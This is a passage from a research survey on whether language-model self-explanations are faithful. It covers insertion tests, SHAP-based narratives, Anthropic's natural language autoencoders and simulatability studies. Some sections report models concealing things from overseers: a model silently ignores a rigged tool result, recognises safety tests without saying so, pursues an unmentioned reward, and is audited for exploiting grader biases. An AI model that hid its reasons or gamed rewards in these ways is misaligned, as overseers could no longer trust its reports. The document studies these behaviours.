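An explanation can pass the insertion test by repeating the entire question. *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words change the answer. Let *I* be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 otherwise, and let *M* be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 otherwise.

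older score = average of *M* when *I* = 1

new score = correlation between *M* and *I*

For example, suppose that 20 of 100 inserted words change the answer. One model mentions 12 of those 20 and 16 of the other 80. A second model mentions 12 of the 20 and 48 of the other 80. Both get 60 per cent by the older score. The correlation is about 0.36 for the first model and zero for the second, so a reader can't tell from the second model's mentions which words mattered.

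Siegel and colleagues tested 62 models with between 500 million and 72 billion parameters, using 20,000 insertions for each of three sets of questions. Larger models scored higher, while training a model to follow instructions made no consistent difference. Much of the variation came from the length of the explanations, because longer ones mention more of the inserted words, whether or not those words matter to the answer.

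This result can be consistent with Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models reason less faithfully, because the two studies measured different things. Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the chain of thought, and a capable model can often answer without one. Siegel and colleagues tested whether the explanation names the words that influenced the answer. A larger model could well be better at naming those words while depending less on the explanation. In the terms of Siegel and colleagues' 2024 paper, it would have more explanatory faithfulness and less causal faithfulness.

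An insertion test therefore cannot detect a bypass unless the researcher keeps the old explanation, as in the measurement of the direct effect.

Parcalabescu and Frank's broader criticism, that such tests detect only self-consistency, applies here too. A network could produce its answers and its explanations with separate parts and still pass. When they ran existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks, the tests gave different results. Their alternative, CC-SHAP, compares each input word's SHAP values for the answer with those for the explanation. It doesn't require changing the question, but they present it as another measure of consistency.

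The criticism limits what passing a test can prove. It applies less to failing one because, as Siegel and colleagues replied, a model must depend on an input if changing that input changes its answer. Looking inside the network can still change the estimate. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced a step's internal values and got a lower figure than text editing gave.

### Supplying the missing fact

Some explanations indicate what would have changed the answer. If a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate answer is that its description lacks a date, a researcher can add a date and ask again. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) ran this test on open models. The candidates were possible answers to a question, such as films or people, each with a short profile.

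Llama 3.1 8B was asked which of two films had the director who died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall*, with the explanation that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating that the director had died in 2010, the model switched to *The Hole in the Wall*. An unrelated sentence of similar length did not change its choice. The added statement was false, but that did not matter for the test because the model's explanation was only that the information was missing.

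In the main comparison, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered about 380 such questions. In 25 cases, the model chose the edited option after receiving the missing fact but not after the unrelated sentence. The reverse happened in seven cases. The odds ratio is 3.57, but the net difference is less than five percentage points because the missing fact made no more difference than the unrelated sentence in most cases.

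That is not strong evidence that the stated reasons were false. A model may have had several reasons for rejecting an option, and supplying a date does not make a film the right answer. The positive result is also uncertain. The added facts read more naturally than the unrelated sentences, and the effect was weaker among pairs in which the two read about equally naturally. A second set of three models showed no statistically reliable effect.

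Rastogi's clearest result came from adding an unrelated sentence to one of six options. The model changed its choice more often when he added the sentence to the option it had rejected than when he added it to one it had not mentioned. Any edit near a close runner-up may be enough to change a decision. Tests that change a question need a comparison of this kind, because otherwise researchers may credit the explanation with an effect that any change would have had.

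Rastogi also found that about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were wrong, because the profile already contained the fact that was supposedly missing. A wrong complaint could still be a faithful explanation if the model had overlooked the fact. A filter could find the wrong complaints by comparing each explanation with the profile, without running the model again.

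## Explanations checked against measurements of the model

To check claims about a model's own workings, a developer first has to make a record to compare them with, because there is no equivalent of a film profile. The record can be a table of SHAP values or a copy of the network's internal values at one point in a text. A simple comparison with the record can then reveal errors in the explanation, without testing each claim on the running model as FAX does.

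### Prose written from attribution scores

The SHAP calculation for a lender with two features extends to any number. For a model with *n* features, the SHAP value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) )

The sum covers every set S of the other features, |S| is the size of the set, and f(S) is the model's average prediction when it has only the features in S. The first bracket is the weight given to the feature's effect when it is added to S. With three features, this weight is 1/3 when the feature is added first, 1/6 when it is added after either one of the other two alone, and 1/3 when it is added last.

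The table below gives invented scores for an applicant like the one who asked for a 48-month loan. The average predicted risk is 0.50 and this applicant's is 0.70. The scores must add up to the difference of 0.20, so features outside the table account for the missing 0.02.

| Feature | Applicant's value | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Loan length | 48 months | +0.14 |
| Checking account balance | 0–200 marks | +0.09 |
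| Credit history | "critical" | −0.05 |

A paragraph that matches the table could read: "The 48-month term did most to raise your predicted risk, followed by your account balance of 0–200 marks. Your credit history, though labelled 'critical', lowered it." Now compare this version: "Your account balance was the main problem. The 36-month term also counted against you, and so did your 'critical' credit history." It contains three errors:

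- *Rank*: the balance comes first, although loan length has the larger score.
- *Value*: the term is 48 months, not 36.
- *Sign*: the credit history lowered the predicted risk.

The rank error puts two features out of place, so rank accuracy is one in three. Sign accuracy is two in three. The faulty paragraph leaves out the amount of the balance, so value accuracy depends on how the researcher scores omissions. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) counts an omitted value as correct, which gives two in three. Van den Bulck and colleagues ignore it, which gives one in two. Under the first rule, a writer can avoid value errors by leaving values out.

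He and Martens built a system that finds and repairs such errors. A language model called the evaluator extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the narrative, and a simple rule compares them with the SHAP table. The evaluator reports only which features have errors and what kind. An optional critic adds instructions, such as moving a sentence or changing "raised" to "lowered", and a third component then rewrites the narrative.

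He and Martens started with 100 narratives about predictions of outcomes such as exam results and strokes, each covering four features. They deliberately chose the worst of four batches written by an older DeepSeek model. In it, 90.0 per cent of ranks, 95.8 per cent of signs and 99.0 per cent of values were correct, but 31 of the 100 narratives contained at least one error. The table shows how many the evaluator still judged faulty after two revisions.

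| Language model | Evaluator only | With critic | With critic and style editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

The best result came without the critic. Claude and GPT-5 could usually work out the correction from the SHAP table in their prompt, while the other three models did much better with explicit instructions. Some of the critic's apparent failures with Claude were false alarms. When a narrative calls one influence "slight" and the next "minor", the evaluator can't tell which ranks higher, and the critic's instructions to reorder sentences did not fix the wording. Having five language models vote on what each narrative stated reduced Claude's total of apparent failures without a critic from three to one.

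The style editor, whose job was to make the prose flow, undid much of the repair work. It sometimes suggested grouping related features or reversing the direction of an influence to fit common sense. The writer also made errors by following common sense. For one student, a lack of family support raised the predicted chance of passing, according to the scores, but the narrative described it as a disadvantage.

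The evaluator that guided the revisions also produced the final counts. He and Martens hand-checked the narratives it flagged but not those it passed, so the table omits any errors the evaluator missed. They argue that such misses are rare, because an earlier validation of a similar extractor found none.

### Errors that differ between social groups

Van den Bulck and colleagues asked whether some groups of people receive less accurate narratives than others. They had five language models explain each of 400 unfavourable predictions about loans, jobs and education from its three largest SHAP values. A different model extracted the claims. Of 100 extractions checked by hand, 94 were fully correct.

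| Language model | Values correct | Signs correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

In 86 per cent of the sign errors, the narrative presented a factor in the person's favour as a reason for the rejection. The "critical" credit history in the loan example is a real value that sounds bad but lowers the predicted risk in that dataset. GPT-4o mini never described this value or two similar ones correctly.

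The researchers found 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy between groups, none of them in narratives by Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. The clearest was in predictions of which employees would leave their jobs. Having one to five years of experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases. Women in the sample were about twice as likely as men to be in that experience range. As a result, the narratives gave the most important feature the right sign for only 37 per cent of women, compared with 70 per cent of men.

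This mistake did not depend on GPT-4o mini being given employees' sex or age. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, accuracy hardly changed (34 and 32 per cent), so hiding such attributes from the model would not fix the mistake. Hiding them also made another error more common. GPT-4o mini replaced an employee's real value with the one most common among successful employees, then explained the invented value, in 20 of 38 cases with the attributes hidden and in 6 with them visible.

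Accurate narratives can still treat groups differently through what they leave out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 assured 38 per cent of non-white law school applicants, and 12 per cent of white ones, that race and gender had played no role. The narratives were limited to 250 words, so this reassurance left less room for other content. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 14.7 per cent of the features outside the top three when the prompt stated the applicant's race, and 28.0 per cent when it did not.

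### When the scores mislead

All these figures measure agreement with the SHAP table, which may itself be a poor description of the model. For example, one hypothetical lender's model predicts a risk of 0.70 if the loan is long and the balance is low, and 0.30 otherwise. Another lender's model starts at 0.30 and adds 0.20 for each of these features. Both models predict a risk of 0.70 for an applicant with both features, and if a missing feature is treated as having an ordinary value, each feature scores 0.20 in both SHAP tables.

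The two applicants could therefore read the same paragraph, with every rank, sign and value correct, even though a shorter loan would reduce the risk to 0.30 at the first lender and only to 0.50 at the second. SHAP calculated the scores correctly in both cases, but its averages do not show that the first model raises the risk only when both problems are present.

Attribution scores can also disagree with the measured effects of changing a model's features. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested this in GPT-2 Small as it processed film reviews. They used a tool to break the network's internal values into thousands of features and trained small classifiers to predict a review's sentiment from those features. They used SHAP and two other attribution methods to score each feature's contribution to the classifiers' predictions.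 They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how far its output shifted between the words "wonderful" and "awful".

With the more complex classifier, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). Their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and when averaged over many reviews, none of them reliably predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between two attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

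In a further test, Xie and Al-Moubayed added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, so they knew what had changed. Attribution ranked a feature that had changed above one that had not about 79 per cent of the time. When they instead deleted the sentiment word from a sentence, it did so 52 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. A narrative based on such scores would be more likely to mention something present in the text than something whose absence mattered.

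This result probably exaggerates the problem for lenders. The scores explained the small classifiers, while the interventions measured GPT-2, and the classifiers may use the same features differently than GPT-2 does. A bank that computes SHAP values directly from its credit model does not have this mismatch.

### Natural language autoencoders

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) try to put into words what a language model computes on the way to its answer, which attribution scores do not describe. For each token the model reads, every layer computes a long list of numbers called an *activation*. The researchers train two copies of the model to translate activations into text and back. The *verbalizer* describes a single activation in fewer than 500 tokens, and the *reconstructor*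 tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

The verbalizer is a generator, and the reconstructor is an interpreter with no bypass, since the text is all it receives. Its output is a list of numbers instead of an answer for a user. If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and R(z) the rebuilt activation, training minimises

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

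1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always returns the average scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. If returning the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 0.70.

Training proceeds in the following steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be representing at the end of each one.
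2. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the guesses. The score reaches about 0.3 to 0.4.
3. The verbalizer then writes its own descriptions. Reinforcement learning favours those that lead to accurate copies, while the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. The score rises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In early runs without the first two steps, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the score went up. Jethani and colleagues identified the same danger in jointly trained networks, where a private code can work as well as a true explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The score fell only slightly, so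 the reconstructor does not seem to depend on a code in the exact wording.

The descriptions helped researchers find things that a model's own text left out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer is 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method for tracing the network's computations supported this.

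They also found signs that Claude represents some safety tests as tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, reports such signs in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, although Claude's text never mentioned a test. The rate was 26 per cent on a well-known set of programming problems and below 1 per cent in real conversations. A transcript counted if any of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, so these percentages are useful mainly for comparing situations.

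Researchers can't directly check whether a model represents a situation as a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the tests more realistic and, separately, pushed the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The rates mostly moved in the expected direction, though several of the differences from the realism changes were within the noise.

An audit tested the descriptions on a case with a known answer. An automated investigator examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had previously trained to exploit the known biases of the models that grade AI responses. With the descriptions, the investigator identified this motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts without seeing the training data. With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

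### False statements in the descriptions

Many sentences in the descriptions are wrong. One description of a short poem quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem. Another description, of a passage on Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. The descriptions get the subject right more often than the details. For Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about themes fitted the text, compared with 28 per cent of claims about named people or things and 24 per cent of claims about finer details.

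The rate of false claims stayed roughly level during training, even as the score improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims tend to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and that deleting a true claim tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but neither sign is reliable for a single sentence. These checks also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Claims about the model's reasoning cannot be checked this way, and there is little reason to expect them to be more accurate.

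Independent researchers later tested how far the descriptions depend on Claude's initial guesses by training autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with altered guesses. In one run, they added to every guess the sentence that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it from all the descriptions within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

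Another run was more worrying. The researchers told Claude to make every guess false, and trained on those guesses.

| Initial guesses | Variance explained after training | Accurate claims before reinforcement learning | Accurate claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders reconstructed activations almost equally well, although one made almost no true claims. Normal training made the claims less accurate. These results come from a small model with limited training data, so they may not apply to Anthropic's autoencoders. But the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with a lower reconstruction score, about 0.61, so the score is evidently a poor guide to truth when comparing autoencoders.

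This may be partly because the reconstruction depends mostly on a few correct words. The false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier work found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more to the reconstruction than the rest of the description.

A false sentence can also help the reconstructor. Suppose the verbalizer names King Sejong whenever a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor learns that "Sejong" indicates this subject, so the name improves the copy even when the text is about another king. Translating the explanation into French would not reveal this problem, because the translation would keep the wrong name.

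A description can also score well while omitting something important. If the part of an activation that represents "this is a test" accounts for 1 per cent of the variance, leaving it out lowers the score by only 0.01, even though it may be the one fact an auditor wants to know. Even a perfect description of an activation may include information that did not affect the answer.

Interventions can address that last problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between the two to Claude's activation, Claude's completion ended in "mouse" or "house" about half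 the time, though the verse was sometimes rather garbled.

In a similar experiment, Claude's instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number and did not mention the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description, and changing the activation to match, produced many more odd numbers. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not contain the new answer. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and did not recur in the public version of the model.

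### Training models to report measurements

An autoencoder learns without any correct descriptions to imitate. If researchers can measure something about a model directly, they can train a model to state the result. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, which first appeared in November 2025, did this for three kinds of question:

- What kinds of text activate a given internal feature?
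- How would the answer change if someone replaced certain internal values, for instance by substituting those for "Rome" while the model completes "Paris is the capital of"?
- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without the hint in the prompt?

They obtained the correct answers by experiment and trained copies of language models to predict them in words. They also trained one model to explain another, to test whether a model explains itself better than another model can. The table shows how often the explanation of Qwen3-8B correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and, if so, to what.

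| Question | Qwen, trained | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal values | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Without training, Qwen reported that the hint had changed its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, although the researchers had chosen questions where it did so about half the time. Many chains of thought don't mention hints, but a short training run on tens of thousands of examples can teach a model to report their effect fairly well.

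Qwen's lead over Llama counts against Sarkar's argument. However, on the question about hints, a copy of Qwen may work out its answer without the hint, which doesn't require observing its own workings. The explainer is also a separate copy, and only that copy was trained, not the model it explains.

A model's advantage in describing its own internal features seems to come more from the explainer being similar to the model than from it being the same model. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.2 out of 100 when it described its own features, and two close relatives scored 77.0 and 77.1. Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and Llama 3.1 70B, nearly nine times larger, scored no more than 74.1. A developer may get better descriptions from a small explainer that resembles the model than from a more capable one that does not.

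In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) used attribution scores to train models to explain their own answers. Each score measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell when they hid a word. Suppose a model labels "I hate waking up early" as "negative" with probability 0.95. If hiding "hate" lowers that probability to 0.55 and hiding any other word hardly changes it, the model would learn to give "hate" as its explanation.

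Researchers trained two versions of Tulu 2, an open model, and counted an explanation as faithful if blacking out the word it named changed the model's answer.

| Task | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short messages | 12.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Natural language inference | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Topic of a news item | 24.8% | 19.9% | 18.5% | 28.1% |

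The rates look low partly because removing one word often cannot change an answer. On the sentiment task, even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built from the scores passed only 34.2 per cent of the time for the smaller model, so the trained model came close to the pass rate of the explanations it was trained on.

Training did not always help. It made the smaller model worse at explaining news topics, and it lowered the larger model's success on natural language inference from 24.3 to 19.2 per cent when that model explained itself by rewriting the sentence so that its answer would change. But training the larger model on sentiment alone improved its choice of words on both of the other tasks, by 7.2 and 4.4 points. Training on correct answers instead of explanations brought little or no such improvement, so the gains do not come simply from practice at the task.

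The test and the training material both depend on blacking out words, which favours the method. The model may also have learned which words usually matter, such as "hate" and "love", without learning how it used them in a particular sentence. Each explanation is also only a single word, far less than the paragraph of reasons that most users see.

### Hidden information and written explanations

A model's explanation can contradict information in its internal values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other determined its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

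The explanation describes a correct way to add, but the tracing found no sign that Claude carried digits. Claude probably learned to explain sums from human-written text and learned to compute them separately, since training rewards a correct total however the network reaches it. The tracing is an estimate because it relies on a simplified model of the network, and the researchers check its results with interventions.

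One possible remedy is to train the model so that its explanation and its internal information match. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had models write a passage of reasoning followed by a claim that software could check, such as whether a proof is valid. They added a small classifier that takes the average of the model's internal values over the passage and predicts the result of the software's check. Training rewards the model when the classifier is right, so information about the result has to be present in those values while the model writes its reasoning.

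In an artificial task, the extra training changed what the model did as well as what it stored. Without this training, a model could write every claim correctly even though its internal values over the reasoning carried almost no information about the claim. The classifier was always right in the main versions after the extra training. Replacing the early internal values for the reasoning then changed the claim as predicted in 73 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 31 per cent without the training.

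The same method failed when models had to explain computer programs. The classifier recovered the correct information 98.6 per cent of the time, and the claims were correct, but the fluent prose described unrelated algorithms. In a hypothetical case, a model might write that a program searches a tree when it sorts a list, then correctly state how its running time grows. A version based on the pretrained GPT-2 failed in the same way, so the small size of the original network does not explain the failure.

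The result makes sense because the training did not penalise the model for writing about the wrong algorithm. The classifier reads internal values, which can encode the running time whatever words the model writes. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by training on the words themselves, but they need a measured answer for every example.

Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations*, control the words directly. Their system recognises emotions or pain from facial movements, such as a lowered brow, and a language model explains the result. For each movement *k*, the recogniser computes a number *z*ₖ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the movement is present. The system adds the following amount to the language model's score for the word that names it:

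β · min(zₖ − ½, 0)

If *z*ₖ is at least one half, the word's score does not change. If *z*ₖ is 0.1 and β is 20, for example, the score falls by 8, which cuts the word's odds to about one three-thousandth of what they were. When the researchers set a movement's number to zero, the explanation stopped mentioning that movement. Explanations that the language model wrote freely did not reliably drop the movement, even though the cause they cited was gone.

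This control keeps absent movements out of the explanation, but the text can still mention a movement that was present and did not affect the result. Huynh and colleagues address this separately by training the recogniser to respond to the movements that a causal diagram marks as relevant and to ignore the others. On videos of people in pain, where an established formula supplies the diagram, agreement between the formula and the movements the system relied on rose from 0.08 to 0.57, while the accuracy of pain detection fell slightly.

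No such formula was available for emotions, so the researchers first estimated the diagram from data. The system then followed its diagram closely, but its agreement with the movements present in the faces stayed at 0.24, no better than without the training. Agreement rose to 0.59 with a diagram based on expert knowledge.

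## Studies of readers and of systems in use

Comparing an explanation with SHAP values or internal activations can show that it is accurate, but not that anyone learns from it. To test whether readers learn from it, researchers ask them to predict the model's answer, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation reflects what determined the answer, the second prediction should be right more often. Researchers use the term *simulatability* for an explanation's ability to improve these predictions.

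### Simulatability and leakage

In the simplest version of the test, a reader sees the sentences about the smiling and frowning children and guesses which label the model chose, then guesses again after reading the model's explanation of that choice. However, the explanation can improve the second guess just by revealing the label.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, devised a correction for this. Their *simulator* tries to predict the model's answer from the question alone, from the question with the explanation, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, they count it as leaking the label. The score then takes three steps:

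1. Sort the explanations into those that leak the label and those that do not.
2. In each group, calculate how much the explanations raise the simulator's accuracy over the question alone.
3. Take the plain average of the two results.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 explanations leak the label. These raise the number of correct predictions from 56 to 76 (25 percentage points). With the other 20, the number falls from 12 to 11 (5 points). The ordinary gain over all 100 is 19 points, but the adjusted score is the unweighted average of 25 and −5, which is 10.

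The plain average prevents leaking explanations from dominating the score when they are more common. It also makes the score sensitive to small groups, since one more correct prediction among the 20 would raise it by 2.5 points. Hase and colleagues do not regard leakage as a fault in itself.

### Predicting answers to related questions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ask for a prediction about a different question, which avoids much of the leakage problem. The reader already knows the original answer, so an explanation that only restates it should not help. The test works as follows:

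1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick a similar question as the counterfactual.
3. A second model, the *predictor*, sees both questions and the original answer. It predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the counterfactual, which shows whether the predictions were right.

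The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records about people, with questions such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave a company. The counterfactual is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, which avoids nonsensical edits such as giving an executive an entry-level salary. The seventh dataset contains moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

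The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five other language models or members of these families acted as predictors, so the experiment had no human readers.

Predictors could often guess the answer without an explanation, which left less room for improvement. Mayne and colleagues therefore report the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved, which they call *normalised simulatability gain*:

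gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. The explanations added 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, a normalised gain of 34.7 per cent. A gain of 100 per cent would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

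The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows the gain for eight of the models and how often all five predictors were wrong despite having the explanation.

| Model | Normalised gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34.9% | 6.2% |
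| GPT-5.2 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations. In the Qwen 3 family, the gain from explanations rose with every increase in model size, but the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 models showed no clear trend. More reasoning before the answer hardly helped. In the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the gain rose mainly in the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

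No predictor can achieve a gain of 100 per cent if a model's answers to the same question vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by running two models repeatedly. For Qwen 3 32B, always predicting the model's most common answer to each question would have achieved a gain of 77.8 per cent, about twice the gain from the explanations. Inconsistency therefore accounts for only part of the shortfall.

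Some of the gain came from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen 3 32B predicted a change 38.8 per cent of the time without explanations and 20.4 per cent with them. Predictors that made fewer of these mistakes benefited less. Explanations raised the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A person who already understands how a model behaves might also benefit less than the average gain would imply.

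The benefit varied by subject, from 42.8 per cent on diabetes to 6.0 per cent on the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, explanations by Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4 per cent, meaning that predictors did worse with them than without them.

Explanations added 11.9 points to the predictors' accuracy when the model rated its confidence as high and 4.5 points when it rated its confidence as low. Highly confident answers were correct less often (57.3 per cent) than the rare low-confidence ones (67.8 per cent). A confident model may have a clearer rule for its answers, even if it is a poor one.

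For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers could also give predictors the full chain of thought. It helped predictors less than the explanation written for the user, although it averaged 722 words and the explanation averaged 135. The researchers prompted the models to include the important factors in the explanation, whereas in a long chain those factors may be harder to find among the other material.

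A developer who wants to help users predict a model may therefore do better to show them a short explanation than the whole chain. This result does not apply to a summary of the chain written by another model, because the summary could leave out a decisive factor or add one. Such a summary would need to be tested separately against the full chain.

### What models know about themselves

A predictor might benefit from any sensible explanation of the answer, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. They used the three strongest models in each family, and no predictor was given an explanation from its own family.

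| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models explained their own answers better than outsiders did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman in her thirties would leave her company. She had a bachelor's degree and a low-paid entry-level sales job, and had joined less than two years earlier. GPT-5.2's main reason was her short time at the company, while Claude's explanation stressed the low salary and junior position for someone of her age and education.

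In the counterfactual, she had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's answer when given that model's explanation, and wrong when given the other model's.

This is evidence against Sarkar's claim that a language model's text cannot reflect how it reached its answer. Part of the advantage could come from the chain of thought, which the model can read when it writes its explanation. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not produce a chain of thought, also had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest.

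The advantage is modest, however. Explanations from other models produced about nine-tenths of the gain, so most of what the predictors learned did not require knowledge that only the model itself had. Models that give the same answer presumably often have similar reasons for it.

Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to the model's privileged access to its own workings, but similarity between the explaining model and the explained one might account for it equally well. Li and colleagues found that close relatives of Llama described its internal features as well as Llama itself did, and Mayne and colleagues left close relatives out of their comparison. Having another GPT-5 model explain GPT-5.2 would be a useful test.

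### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate of such explanations ranged from 5.8 to 15.1 per cent across the ten models they list, and was about 7 per cent for the leading ones. The predictors may already have been wrong before reading, so some of these explanations may have failed to correct a mistake rather than caused it.

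The clearest case is a moral dilemma in which a self-driving car has lost its brakes. It can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path was "generally preferred over swerving" into people.

The counterfactual put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Under the stated principle, the car should still have continued into the barrier, and all the predictors expected this. GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, and so did Claude Opus 4.5, which had explained its first answer by the principle of not actively harming others. Both models chose the men's deaths in both versions. The most obvious explanation is the men's sex, though each model answered each version only once.

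In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000 in 1994. Its explanation relied mainly on her occupation and did not mention her race or marital status. When the record described a black, divorced woman with the same job and education, Claude predicted that she earned less.

Despite such cases, the averages do not support the conclusion that models mostly conceal their use of sensitive characteristics. For each feature, Mayne and colleagues compared how often explanations were highly misleading when the feature changed and when it did not. In the income data, the two rates were about the same for race, sex and age, but explanations were highly misleading more often when education or occupation changed. In the breast cancer data, the rate was 1.83 times as high when the counterfactual changed whether the patient had received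 radiotherapy. At least in questions of this kind, the models' explanations seem to be less reliable about the effect of relevant facts than about the effect of sensitive characteristics.

### Highly rated prose that does not improve decisions

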